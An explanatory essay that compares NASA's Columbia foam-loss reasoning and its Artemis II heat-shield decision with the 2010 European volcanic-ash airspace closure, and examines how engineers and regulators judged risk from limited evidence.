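Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces of it came off in flight. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia launched on mission STS-107, a piece hit the orbiter's left wing. It came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing through the damage, and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

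NASA had known about foam loss for almost 20 years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the left ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the board told it to review the pictures again. Until 2002, NASA classified each loss it noticed as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required engineers to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. But NASA closed the first anomaly, in 1983, after repairing the orbiter's tiles, and there is no record that anyone corrected the cause of the foam loss.

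On 7 October 2002, the foam ramp on STS-112 lost a piece of about four litres, which gouged a booster's attachment ring. This time managers decided not to classify the loss as an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause, but the deadline slipped until after two more missions. At the readiness review for the first of these, STS-113, the project's manager argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, that the ramp's design had not changed, and that foam loss was no more likely than before. The design had in fact changed, and the other two arguments gave no reason to expect less foam to fall.

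NASA's safety office told the same meeting that there was a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off that area. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, and had treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had seen the right one shed foam. The 99 percent figure presumably came from dividing one loss by the 122 ramps on those flights, which gives a 0.8 percent chance of loss. At the board's rate of 10 percent a flight, the chance of at least one loss in the next two missions was 19 percent.

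The project also cited 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam. By the formula for failure-free trials, that record is compatible with a risk of up to 2.6 percent per flight. The project counted three flights on which a ramp had shed foam, and for such flights the formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent.

During Columbia's flight, engineers assessed the foam strike with Crater, a partly empirical model built from Apollo-era data and calibrated on projectiles far smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. NASA also had no suitable tool for the wing's leading edge, which was made of brittle carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers concluded that the strike was no threat, and managers treated the damage as something to repair after landing. NASA knew that foam could cause damage, but it had no sound model for predicting whether a large piece would make a hole in the wing.

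Even after the accident, an impression persisted that foam could not break a carbon panel. The board had this tested on real panels from other orbiters. The first shot made a 14 cm crack. In the second, on 7 July 2003, a gas gun fired 0.76 kg of foam at 237 metres per second into a panel that had flown 26 missions on Atlantis, and the foam punched a hole of about 41 by 43 cm. Warwick reported in Flightglobal that the damage surprised the testers. The panels had proved much tougher than their specification required, which may have helped sustain the belief that foam could not damage them.

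### Avcoat and the skip entry

Orion is the crew capsule of Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. When returning from the Moon, it enters the atmosphere at nearly 40,000 km an hour, about 40 percent faster than a capsule returning from the International Space Station, and its heat shield reaches about 2,760 °C. The shield is a dish five metres across, covered with 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material made of silica fibres and resin that dates from the Apollo programme.

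Avcoat is ablative, meaning it protects the capsule by wearing away. Heat turns the surface to char, which erodes slowly and carries heat off with it. Below the char, hot Avcoat decomposes and gives off gas. The gas can escape through the porous char but can hardly pass through the fresh Avcoat that made up most of Orion's first Moon shield. Venting therefore depends on the surface staying hot enough to keep charring.

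Artemis I, Orion's first flight around the Moon, carried no crew and ended on 11 December 2022 with a skip entry. The capsule dipped into the upper atmosphere to lose speed, used its lift to climb back out, and then descended to the Pacific. A skip lets the capsule fly further after it first meets the atmosphere, so controllers can target a precise landing site or avoid bad weather.

In Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, an engineer familiar with the investigation explained how the shield lost material. During the capsule's first dip into the atmosphere, the shield charred and vented gas normally. As the capsule climbed, the heating eased and charring paused, but the deeper layers were still hot and producing gas. The trapped gas built up pressure and opened cracks and pockets in the material. When the capsule descended again and the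 surface reheated, pieces broke off.

### The damage on Artemis I and its cause

Engineers found damage in more than 100 places on Orion's heat shield. Char had come away in chunks and left a trail of debris behind the capsule. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA said a crew would have been safe.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) warned that the debris was large and plentiful enough that it could have disabled one of the parachutes. Cabin temperature readings would not show that danger. Three of the four bolts that hold the capsule to its service module had also melted more than predicted, because of an error in the thermal model. If a bolt melts too far, hot gas can get behind the heat shield and break up the capsule.

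NASA released little about the damage while it investigated. As SpaceNews reported, the only pictures of the shield came out in the inspector general's report, 17 months after the flight.

NASA's investigation was thorough. *NASA Identifies Cause of Artemis I Orion Heat Shield Char Loss* (2024) describes about 200 samples cut from the shield and 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. Some of the tests used an arc jet, a wind tunnel that blasts a sample with electrically heated gas. The best clue was that the Avcoat had neither cracked nor lost char in a small part of the shield that happened to be more permeable than the rest. That part had gone through the same re-entry as the rest of the shield, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. It is still weaker evidence than a real one, because the more permeable part may also have differed in other ways.

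### Why the ground tests missed the cracking

Before Artemis I, NASA simulated the skip on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion met in flight. At those rates, permeable char formed quickly, the gas escaped and the samples behaved as expected. The milder heating in flight made char form more slowly while the material kept producing gas.

Testing at the severe end of a range, as engineers often do, can miss failures that occur under milder conditions when the same factor both causes a problem and relieves it. In Orion's heat shield, heat produces the gas but also the char that lets the gas out. The dangerous heating rates turned out to be the moderate ones, and the tests used rates too high to reveal the fault.

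The launch tower is a second example from the same flight. According to the Office of Inspector General, NASA's acoustic tests focused on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20 hertz, and NASA relied mainly on shuttle data for the low frequencies. Vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz then shook open the enclosures around the tower's electrical equipment and let in corrosive exhaust.

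Apollo's engineers knew that Avcoat must let gas through and designed their heat shields accordingly. Apollo capsules flew skip entries without this problem, according to Spaceflight Now. Orion's Avcoat had a slightly different formula and came in large blocks, whereas Apollo's filled the cells of a honeycomb. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reports that Amit Kshatriya, then head of NASA's Moon to Mars programme, blamed these changes and a gradual loss of knowledge about how to make the material.

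People at NASA had understood this cause of failure in the 1960s, but the people who approved Orion's tests apparently had not. Whether it was a known cause before Artemis I therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. After December 2022, NASA knew that its models left out a way the shield could fail, and it had another shield of the same design waiting to fly.

### The decision of December 2024

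That shield was for Artemis II, which would take four astronauts around the Moon. Technicians had finished bonding its blocks in July 2020, more than two years before Artemis I flew. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) explains that NASA had made it even less permeable than the first so that its bonds to the capsule would be easier to test. NASA did not know that reducing the permeability also made a different kind of failure more likely.

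NASA could replace Orion's heat shield with a more permeable one, which would delay the mission by at least 18 months, or keep the shield and change the re-entry path. Critics later pressed for a third option, an uncrewed flight on the new path, which would have required another rocket and more time.

On 5 December 2024, NASA announced that it would fly the crew with the existing heat shield but change Orion's re-entry path. It moved the launch from September 2025 to April 2026. Under the new rule, Orion could travel no more than 1,775 nautical miles (3,287 km) between entering the atmosphere and the end of heating. This shortened the skip, so the shield would spend less time at the moderate heating rates that had trapped the gas.

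The change was an operating limit, and NASA could enforce it more easily than the FAA could with severe icing, because engineers could calculate Orion's path before launch. But Kshatriya said the limit removed about half of each launch window. It would also give the capsule less room to steer around bad weather and expose the shield to higher sustained heating.

NASA chose the higher heating because it would keep the char permeable. It also arguably brought the flight closer to the conditions of the original ground tests, in which Avcoat had performed well. Seven months earlier, the Office of Inspector General had warned that a new path could worsen the char loss or introduce new failures. It recommended that NASA make sure it understood the root cause before launch, although senior officials had admitted they might never find a definitive one.

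In April 2024, NASA appointed an independent team to check the Orion heat shield investigation. Its chairman, Paul Hill, had been lead flight director for the shuttle's return to service after Columbia. Agency leaders told those working on the problem to understand the physics and not worry about building a case for flight, according to *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion's Heat Shield*, a report by SpacePolicyOnline. At the STS-113 review, by contrast, managers accepted a case for flight while the search for a cause was still under way.

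Hill's team agreed with NASA on the cause. In the interview *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, he said that two people had at first felt strongly that the shield was not good enough to fly as built. NASA's testing and its engineers' openness persuaded the team, which reached every conclusion unanimously. That agreement is better evidence than if everyone had agreed from the start. But the public version of the team's report is redacted, so outsiders cannot check what changed the two people's minds.

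### Predicting cracks and surviving them

NASA had to predict how a full-size heat shield would behave on a re-entry path that none had flown. Its Crack Identification Tool, a computer model tuned to data from Artemis I, was meant to make this prediction. That data came from a single re-entry, and nobody could reproduce all of its conditions on the ground.

Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought the tool was no better than Crater. His reasons, as Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, were that the tool did not calculate cracking from the underlying physics and that permeability varied by a factor of a thousand. Idle Words' *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly*, an essay against the mission, adds that NASA used the same tools and models that had failed to predict the damage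 on Artemis I.

Comparing the crack tool's method with Crater's is fair, because both extrapolate a fit beyond the data behind it. But in 2003 NASA needed Crater to show that damage that had already happened was harmless, whereas it used the crack tool to support a change that the permeable patches and arc-jet tests gave it independent reason to expect would help.

NASA also tested what would happen if the prediction was wrong. Moon Monday, a space newsletter, quotes the journalist Eric Berger on tests in which engineers considered the loss of large chunks of the shield, down to the composite structure beneath. New Space Economy says the engineers exposed this structure to extreme heat for up to 10 minutes, and heating on the new path would last roughly 8 minutes, compared with 14 on Artemis I. The site is not a strong source, so these figures need confirmation. Krishna reports the conclusion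 that even if an entire block came off, the carbon-fibre structure would hold and the crew would return safely.

This bounding analysis was probably the best part of NASA's case. It does not depend on knowing why a block comes off, so it would still hold if the crack tool turned out to be wrong. However, it covers only failures no worse than the worst case it assumes. An analysis of losing one block would not cover the more severe loss of several neighbouring ones, and an analysis of heat reaching the structure would not cover debris hitting a parachute.

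### The critics and the January meeting

Camarda did not accept that NASA had found the root cause. He objected that NASA had no validated analysis combining all the physics, and he wanted more researchers from universities and the Department of Energy to review the work. In a March 2025 post quoted in IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis 2 Rocket Heat Shield Flaw Could Endanger Astronauts*, he argued that the thin chips coming off samples in the arc jet were a different failure from the one in flight. He said that on Artemis I a crack more than an inch below the surface had released large chunks, some of them before the skip.

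If chunks of char came off before the skip, gas trapped during the climb doesn't fully explain the loss. The engineer quoted by Spaceflight Now had said the char broke up during the second descent. NASA said its instruments had given it insight into when the char came off, but the timing remained in dispute.

In Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a materials expert and heat shield engineer, blamed the design. He argued that making a proven material in a new way had introduced risks that NASA had not accounted for. Apollo's honeycomb divided the Avcoat into more than 360,000 cells, and Camarda said that a crack can travel much further through a large block. Pope expected the mission to succeed but judged, without a calculation, that the risk of a heat shield failure was between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. Even 1 in 50 is very high when NASA was already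 preparing a better shield.

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025 and invited Camarda to a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts about the shield, also took part, as did Hill, NASA's investigators and two reporters. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he had expected a technical discussion, but that Isaacman opened by saying the decision was final and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes a report by one of the journalists, which also says that Isaacman had already accepted the plan. Isaacman hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns.

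Olivas changed his mind because of the worst-case analysis and the access he received, which included independent tests done on his behalf. In a CNN interview carried by KEYT, he still called Orion's shield "a deviant heat shield" and said NASA would not want to give it to its astronauts. He also agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete picture of the physics. KEYT describes him as a member of a NASA-appointed review team, so he was not entirely an outsider.

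Olivas and Camarda disagreed more about how much a decision-maker needs to understand than about the evidence. Camarda considered the incomplete explanation of the cracking a reason not to carry a crew. Olivas accepted the gap because he thought the capsule would survive even if the explanation was wrong. If the worst case tested was severe enough and the tests were sound, Olivas had the better argument. Camarda's request for an uncrewed flight didn't depend on either condition.

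Camarda also complained that the agency had put the problem off. "We could have solved this problem way back when," he said in the CNN report carried by AccuWeather. Nearly 40 months passed between the end of Artemis I and the launch of Artemis II, more than twice the minimum delay NASA gave for a new shield. But NASA spent almost two years of that time finding out what a new shield would need to do differently.

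The crew backed the decision. The commander, Reid Wiseman, said anyone who had sat through the briefings would be just as comfortable with it. The pilot, Victor Glover, said the critics had made the team more careful but had not been in the meetings from the first day. That answer was unlikely to satisfy a critic who had just left a meeting without being able to present.

### The return of Artemis II

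Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. Navy divers photographed the heat shield under water. In its first assessment, *NASA on Track for Future Missions with Initial Artemis II Assessments*, NASA (2026) reported far fewer and smaller char losses than on Artemis I, and said the shield's behaviour was consistent with the arc-jet tests.

The fuller review came on 15 October. In *Rigorous Analysis Confirms NASA's Artemis II Heat Shield Performance*, NASA (2026) counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and attributed the reduction to the shorter path. According to The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026), a summary of the review, the capsule entered the atmosphere within 192 feet (59 metres) of its target. NASA had therefore kept very close to the path its argument relied on. The seams between the blocks and the Avcoat around the separation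 bolts behaved much as they had on Artemis I.

Sources disagree about whether the capsule still skipped. Before the flight, NASA's entry director, Rick Henfling, told Krishna that the capsule would make a shorter skip. In a paper presented in September 2026, Joseph Ferguson of NASA and 28 co-authors described the path as having no skip entry, according to OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026). The sources may differ only in terminology.

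Hill, by then a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", according to a report reproduced in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*. He had also led the review that endorsed NASA's explanation, so he was partly judging his own work. Engineers are still cutting samples from the shield and comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to see how much material wore away. The samples may show whether the shield has cracks below the surface that had not yet released any char.

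### Judging the decision by its result

A safe return says little about how risky the flight was. Suppose that, before launch, somebody thought it equally likely that the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 5, Pope's highest figure, or 1 in 1,000. A safe return has an 80 percent chance in the first case and a 99.9 percent chance in the second. After the landing, the probability of the 1-in-5 case falls only from 50 percent to 44 percent:

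0.8 / (0.8 + 0.999) = 0.44

If the risk was either 1 in 1,000 or Pope's lower figure of 1 in 50, and both were equally likely before the flight, a success reduces the probability of Pope's figure only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Pope had said that the mission would probably succeed, so its success does not refute him. Without a prior estimate, one flight without a failure shows only that the risk is below 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

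The count of damaged spots is much better evidence. If the path had made no difference, the second shield should have come back with about 100 damaged spots or more, because it was less permeable. It came back with nine. Spots on one shield are not independent trials, but a drop of this size is hard to put down to luck. NASA had also made a prediction that the flight could have proved wrong. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, had told Krishna beforehand to expect some char loss, but less than on Artemis I.

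So the flight strongly supports NASA's claim that a shorter path reduces cracking. It also counts against Camarda's view that the arc-jet tests had produced a different failure from the one on Artemis I, but more weakly, because the small losses on Artemis II might match the tests even if the large ones on Artemis I did not. The flight did not directly test the worst-case analysis, since no reported damage came close to the loss of a whole block. The evidence on whether the capsule would survive such a loss still comes from work done on the ground.

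In October 2002, shuttle managers accepted the rationale that foam loss was harmless. STS-113 flew on that rationale and returned safely, which seemed to support it. But the safe return was misleading evidence, because the shuttle had launched at night, so there were no pictures of the tank and nobody knows whether the ramp shed foam. Columbia was lost on the next mission, which flew with the same rationale and the same kind of ramp.

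It is fairer to judge each decision by what NASA knew at the time and what it did with that knowledge. Before STS-113, NASA had no explanation for the foam loss, changed nothing and relied on past flights. Before Artemis II, it had an explanation with good physical evidence, changed the condition it blamed, examined what would happen if that explanation was wrong and had outsiders check the work. The Artemis II decision would have been much better than the STS-113 decision even if the mission had ended badly.

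This does not show that NASA was right to carry a crew, because an uncrewed flight would have produced the same count of nine spots without risking four lives. How much delay and money it was worth to avoid that risk depends on values as much as engineering, and The Space Review reports that NASA's administrator wanted to reach the Moon before China. NASA was also late in consulting Camarda, its best-known critic. It heard from him 13 months after announcing the decision, at a meeting that could not change it.

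### The new shield for Artemis III

From Artemis III onwards, NASA is changing the heat shield material instead of relying on the re-entry path alone. The new Avcoat is more uniform and more permeable, which should let gas escape even when charring slows. Technicians have installed the Artemis III shield.

This addresses the cause, but it also means that Artemis II tested a shield design that NASA will not use again. Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026) reports that Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit in 2027, where the crew will practise manoeuvres with prototype lunar landers. A capsule returning from the Moon arrives about 40 percent faster than one returning from low Earth orbit, so it carries about twice as much kinetic energy per kilogram (1.4² = 1.96). Artemis III will therefore test the new Avcoat under considerably milder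 heating than a lunar return.

Artemis I showed that Avcoat can withstand one level of heating and crack at another. If the new material has a weakness that appears only at the speed of a return from the Moon, engineers will have to find it in ground tests. Otherwise it will first appear on Artemis IV, planned for 2028, while astronauts are returning from the Moon's surface.

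## Reopening European airspace to volcanic ash in 2010

In April 2010, European authorities stopped most of the continent's air traffic while they tried to find out how much volcanic ash a jet engine could withstand. They knew that ash could stop engines, and forecasters could predict where the cloud from Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, would drift. But they had no accepted model for estimating how much damage a given amount of ash would do to an engine.

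### What ash does inside a jet engine

Volcanic ash consists of sharp fragments of rock and glass. *Volcanic Ash*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives the ash's melting point as about 1,100 °C, while the core of a large jet engine runs at 1,400 °C or more at normal thrust. Ash entering the engine therefore scours the compressor blades, melts around the combustor and sticks to the nozzle guide vanes, the fixed blades that direct hot gas into the turbine.

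*Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, by the Rolls-Royce engineers Clarkson and Simpson, identifies the deposit on these vanes as the main danger. The deposit narrows the gaps between the vanes, so less gas gets through and the compressor has to push against a higher pressure. A compressor's surge margin is how far it is from the point where the flow through it breaks down. Once the deposit has used up this margin, the engine surges and can stop. Erosion of the compressor also reduces the margin, but much less. Ash also blocks cooling passages and contaminates the oil, which shortens an engine's life without stopping it in flight.

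The two best-known encounters involved Boeing 747s. In 1982, ash from Galunggung in Indonesia stopped the engines of British Airways Flight 9, and in 1989 ash from Redoubt in Alaska did the same to KLM Flight 867. Both crews restarted their engines after losing height and landed safely. Clarkson and Simpson doubt the usual explanation, that the ash on the vanes cooled, cracked and fell off, because photographs of engines that stopped in ash and never restarted show that very little had fallen away. They point out that the crews restarted their engines 10,000 to 15,000 feet below the height at which a restart is normally possible, where denser air could push enough flow past the deposit.

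The two flights showed that dense ash can stop an airliner's engines within minutes, but they gave almost no information about thin ash, which covered most of Europe in 2010.

### The rule to avoid all ash

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, had a rule that the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation* quotes as "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid". Nobody needed a transfer model to apply this operating limit. According to FlightGlobal, the world's aviation authorities had formally concluded through ICAO that aircraft could always fly round an ash cloud, so they saw no need for detailed guidance for cases where aircraft couldn't.

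As long as aircraft could fly around ash, manufacturers lost nothing by recommending zero exposure, and the industry had little reason to learn how much ash engines could tolerate. AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reported that when manufacturers were asked in 2010 how much ash their engines could take, they said they did not know because they had never tried. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had no certification specifications for ash.

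The *COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, a record of a discussion among ash specialists, notes that scientists had repeatedly asked airlines and manufacturers for a numerical limit on ash. They asked at a meeting in Paris in 2008 and again at a workshop in Chile in March 2010, a month before the closure.

Even a ban on flying through any ash requires a threshold concentration, because forecasters have to draw the edge of the cloud somewhere. They drew it at a predicted 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³), close to the lowest concentration that satellites can detect. Padhraic Kelleher, the CAA's head of airworthiness, later told a conference in Iceland that the area inside this line became a no-fly zone. He said "we did not know" whether aircraft could have safely tolerated more ash.

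### From closure to reopening

Eyjafjallajökull began to emit ash plumes on Wednesday 14 April. According to the CAA timeline, the cloud reached Scotland early the next morning. From midday NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, stopped handling commercial flights in contaminated airspace, and other countries did the same as the ash reached them. EUROCONTROL (2010), the European air traffic organisation, counted 20,842 flights that Thursday, 11,659 on Friday and 4,886 on Saturday, compared with 22,653 the previous Saturday.

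On Friday 16 April, the CAA held a conference call with almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly in slightly denser ash than the rule allowed. On Saturday, an operator in Penzance, in the far south-west of England, found ash on an aircraft after it landed. On Sunday, engine manufacturers asked for more data on the contamination before they would agree to any limit. On Monday, European transport ministers settled on a three-zone system, but the manufacturers still had not agreed on how much ash an engine could withstand.

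On Tuesday 20 April, the CAA's board held an emergency meeting at 17:30 and accepted an ash limit of 2 mg/m³, ten times the old contour value. UK airspace reopened at 22:00. Nine engine manufacturers publicly backed the limit. Airlines could fly with extra inspections between 0.2 and 2 mg/m³, but not at higher concentrations.

*The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing by IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports more than 100,000 cancelled flights. At the peak, on 18 and 19 April, the closure grounded just under 30 percent of the world's scheduled passenger capacity. A European Commission official estimated direct losses at €1.7 billion for airlines and €317 million for airports. An OECD economist estimated that Europe lost $5 billion in output, counting the effects on airlines, hotels and stranded workers.

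The ash came back in May and exceeded the new limit, which closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland between 3 and 5 May. The CAA had been keeping aircraft a further 60 miles from the densest ash, but it dropped this buffer on 11 May, according to an earlier report by AIN (2010). On 17 May the no-fly limit rose to 4 mg/m³. FlightGlobal reports that the UK and Irish authorities required each airline to assess the risk to its own fleet with its manufacturers, and to agree with them how long an aircraft could spend between 2 and 4 mg/m³, so the limit took account of time as well as concentration for the first time.

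### What the test flights could show

During the closure, airlines and manufacturers flew aircraft without passengers. According to the CAA, some followed a research aircraft that measured the ash, and engineers inspected the engines before and after. These flights were useful because engineers knew both how much ash the engines had been exposed to and what condition they were in afterwards.

A flight without instruments showed much less. Manfred Birnfeld, a flight test engineer at Airbus, said that probing for ash means something "only together with precise measurement of what is encountered". An undamaged engine may have tolerated the ash or may never have met any. Patrick Emmott of Rolls-Royce said that engines that should have flown through ash, according to the forecasts, usually showed no exposure when inspected.

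Even with perfect measurements, a few flights could not have established that the risk was low. By the formula for failure-free trials, ten flights without a failure leave an upper limit of 26 percent on the chance of failure, and that limit applies only to the ash concentrations and durations those flights encountered. A professor of mechanical engineering told FlightGlobal at the time that damage may also build up from one flight to the next without being easy to detect. The test flights could show that thin ash did no immediate harm, but not how close it came to doing so.

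### Where the 2 milligrams came from

The main evidence for the limit was a Rolls-Royce chart. It plotted known cases of engines exposed to ash against the ash concentration, and became known as the "Safe-to-Fly" chart (Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack, 2016, *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding*). Regulators used the chart to decide how airlines could use the Met Office's forecasts of ash concentration.

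The chart can't have had many points on it. Clarkson and Simpson count about 239 known encounters between aircraft and ash up to 2014, and suspect that at least half of all encounters go unreported. Very few of the known encounters allow an estimate of both the ash concentration and the time the aircraft spent in the cloud. A 2014 version of the chart had only 11 events, even though the closure had prompted people to start looking for them four years earlier.

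The most important points on the chart, the 1982 and 1989 flights, were also uncertain because Rolls-Royce had to estimate the ash concentrations from calculations of erosion and ash build-up in the engines. It later reassessed both flights using satellite data, dispersion modelling and evidence on visibility, and redrew the chart in 2012. *The Impact Volcanic Ash has on Jet Engines* (Clarkson, 2013) also reports on a model that estimates how long an engine keeps running in ash, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of ten.

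Clarkson's slides from that year label 2 mg/m³ as the predicted concentration "used to get flights going in 2010". *Ash deposition and what damage this can cause the engine* (Clarkson, 2016) labels it "A number agreed in 2010". Both descriptions seem fair. The limit was a judgement that engines had a comfortable margin at that level, based on a handful of bad encounters with much denser ash and some harmless ones with thin ash. Nobody had tested engines to find the concentration that makes them fail and then set the limit safely below it.

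Accounts also differ on why the limit changed. In their summary, the ash specialists attribute the change to monitoring flights and pressure from airlines. The CAA's chief executive denied that airlines had pushed the regulator into anything and said it had achieved "what often takes years in 96 hours". Nobody can run a programme of engine tests in 96 hours, so most of what changed was how people used data they already had. Pressure from airlines may well explain why they looked at the data that week, but it doesn't make their interpretation wrong.

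### Whether the closure was excessive

Gunther Matschnigg, IATA's director of safety and operations, called the closure "risk aversion, not risk management". He argued that Europe should have learned from airlines that regularly fly near volcanoes. When flying at night or in cloud, for example, Alaska Airlines plans to stay at least 35 nautical miles from any known or forecast ash. British Airways kept 100 nautical miles from a visible plume and said this had always been safe.

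But these procedures are for flying around ash, and in April 2010 there were hardly any routes around it. British Airways also couldn't say how often it had used them or how much residual ash its aircraft had encountered. A better argument for Matschnigg's side is Emmott's finding that engines often hadn't encountered ash where it was expected. If the forecasts predicted ash where the air was clean, the authorities closed more airspace than even their own rule required.

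The costs allow a rough check. Dividing $5 billion by 100,000 flights gives about $50,000 per cancelled flight, and the cancellations affected about 10 million passenger journeys, or 100 people per flight. Suppose that losing an aircraft with 100 people on board counts as a loss of $1 billion (an assumption, chosen for roundness). Cancelling was then worth the money if the risk of losing the aircraft was above

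50,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

A risk of 1 in 20,000 per flight would mean five crashes over 100,000 flights. If ash was likely to cause fewer than five, then on these figures the closure cost more than it saved. But no regulator would knowingly approve a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times a risk of 1 in 10 million. If the risk was between those two levels, an economist would have let the aircraft fly, but a safety regulator would have grounded them. On 15 April nobody could say whether the risk from thin ash was above, within or below this range.

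Given that ignorance, the CAA was right to close the airspace at first. Reopening on the first day would have meant flying passengers through ash that manufacturers had told airlines to avoid. It is much harder to defend the failure to fund research in the years before, when scientists were asking for a number and nobody paid to find one. Clarkson estimated in 2013 that a research programme could partly reduce the uncertainty about engines for £1.5 million to £2 million, and substantially reduce it for more than £15 million. The larger sum is about 1 percent of what airlines lost in April 2010.

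The losses made the question urgent, but they were not evidence of how much ash the engines could tolerate, which was the same on 20 April as on 14 April. The cost of keeping aircraft on the ground should affect how much risk to accept and how much to spend on measuring it, but treating that cost as evidence that the risk is low is dangerous.

### From concentration to dose

The limit of 2 mg/m³ had an obvious weakness, since an engine that spends six hours in thin ash takes in far more than one that crosses it in ten minutes. Rolls-Royce therefore moved to the ash dose, the concentration multiplied by the time spent in it. Clarkson and Simpson find that no engine on their enlarged chart had a safety problem below about 6 gram-seconds per cubic metre (g s/m³). An engine reaches that dose after 50 minutes at the 2010 limit:

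0.002 g/m³ × 3,000 s = 6 g s/m³

They explain the damage with a simple model of the mass of ash, m, stuck to the guide vanes:

dm/dt = ζCW/ρ − λm

where C is the concentration of ash, W the mass of air entering the engine core each second, ρ the density of the outside air, ζ the share of the ash that sticks, and λ the rate at which the deposit sheds. For an engine that starts clean, the solution is

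m = (ζCW/ρλ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Over a short time t, this is close to (ζW/ρ) × Ct, so the deposit depends only on the dose. Over a long time, the deposit levels off at ζCW/ρλ. In thin ash it may level off before it chokes the engine, so a given dose does less harm when it arrives slowly. The evidence for shedding comes from Rolls-Royce engines that flew through dense ash in the 1980s and then ran in clean air. Engineers could estimate how much ash was left in them after about 30 minutes, 4 hours and 16 hours.

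Clarkson and Simpson use this model and the chart to propose a limit of 15 g s/m³ for a notional modern engine, for use at ash concentrations between 0.2 and 5 mg/m³. They ignore ash at concentrations below 0.2 mg/m³, and aircraft do not fly in concentrations above 5 mg/m³.

Suppose a flight spends 30 minutes where the forecast is for up to 2 mg/m³ and 10 minutes where it is for up to 5. The airline assumes the worst value in each band:

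(0.002 × 1,800) + (0.005 × 600) = 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 g s/m³

A second flight on the same route brings the engine's dose to 13.2, and a third would bring it to 19.8. The dose carries over from one flight to the next until the engine is inspected, so the airline has to inspect it after the second flight. A limit of 2 mg/m³ on concentration alone would have banned this route but allowed six hours at 2 mg/m³, a dose of 43.2.

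Assuming the highest ash concentration in each band is a cautious bounding analysis, because much of the air inside a contour contains far less ash than that, or none, although small pockets may contain more.

The largest engine test came in 2015, when NASA and the US Air Force fed volcanic ash about 7,000 years old into an engine of a C-17 transport aircraft. They were developing ways to monitor engine health and used the ash to wear the engine out. Clarkson reports 427 minutes at about 1 mg/m³ and 410 minutes at 10 mg/m³, or doses of roughly 26 and 246 g s/m³. During the second stage, the running temperature rose by about 12 °C and ash built up on the vanes, but the engine kept running. This is encouraging for the proposed limit, but the test covered only one engine, on the ground, and the vanes are most vulnerable at cruise or near the top of a climb.

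The model has other weaknesses. Clarkson and Simpson's chart has 24 events, too few for reliable statistical analysis, and nine of them involve sand or dust instead of ash. Donald Dingwell, a volcanologist quoted by PreventionWeb, found that ash generally melts at lower temperatures than sand, so tests with sand badly understate the damage. Rolls-Royce also keeps the values behind its calculations confidential and has a commercial interest in engines that can fly through ash.

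### The rules in 2025 and 2026

By the time another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, European authorities had replaced the no-fly zone with an "area of high contamination", which airlines could enter with an approved safety case. Airlines cancelled 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe over three days, according to the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. The ash event was different from the one in 2010 and shorter, so the new rules only partly explain why there were so few cancellations.

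The same three bands still apply in the UK. Between 0.2 and 2 mg/m³, an airline needs its own risk assessment. According to manufacturers, short flights at these concentrations should not significantly reduce safety margins. Above 2 mg/m³, the CAA must also have accepted a safety case. At 4 mg/m³ and above, the airline must also satisfy itself that no ash that dense is present at the time of the flight. Worldwide, ICAO's *Flight Safety and Volcanic Ash* (2021) makes the airline responsible for the assessment and the national regulator responsible for checking it. The airline must also show that it can interpret its data and resolve conflicts between sources.

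Ash forecasts have become more detailed. Since 27 November 2025, the ash centres in London and Toulouse have published expected concentrations on a grid, in layers 5,000 feet deep, with the probability that concentrations will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 mg/m³. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) says the other seven centres should follow from 26 November 2026. Airlines with their regulator's approval can use the forecasts to plan routes based on how much ash their engines can tolerate, rather than on whether ash is visible. The Met Office told FlightGlobal (2025) that a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause about half as much disruption.

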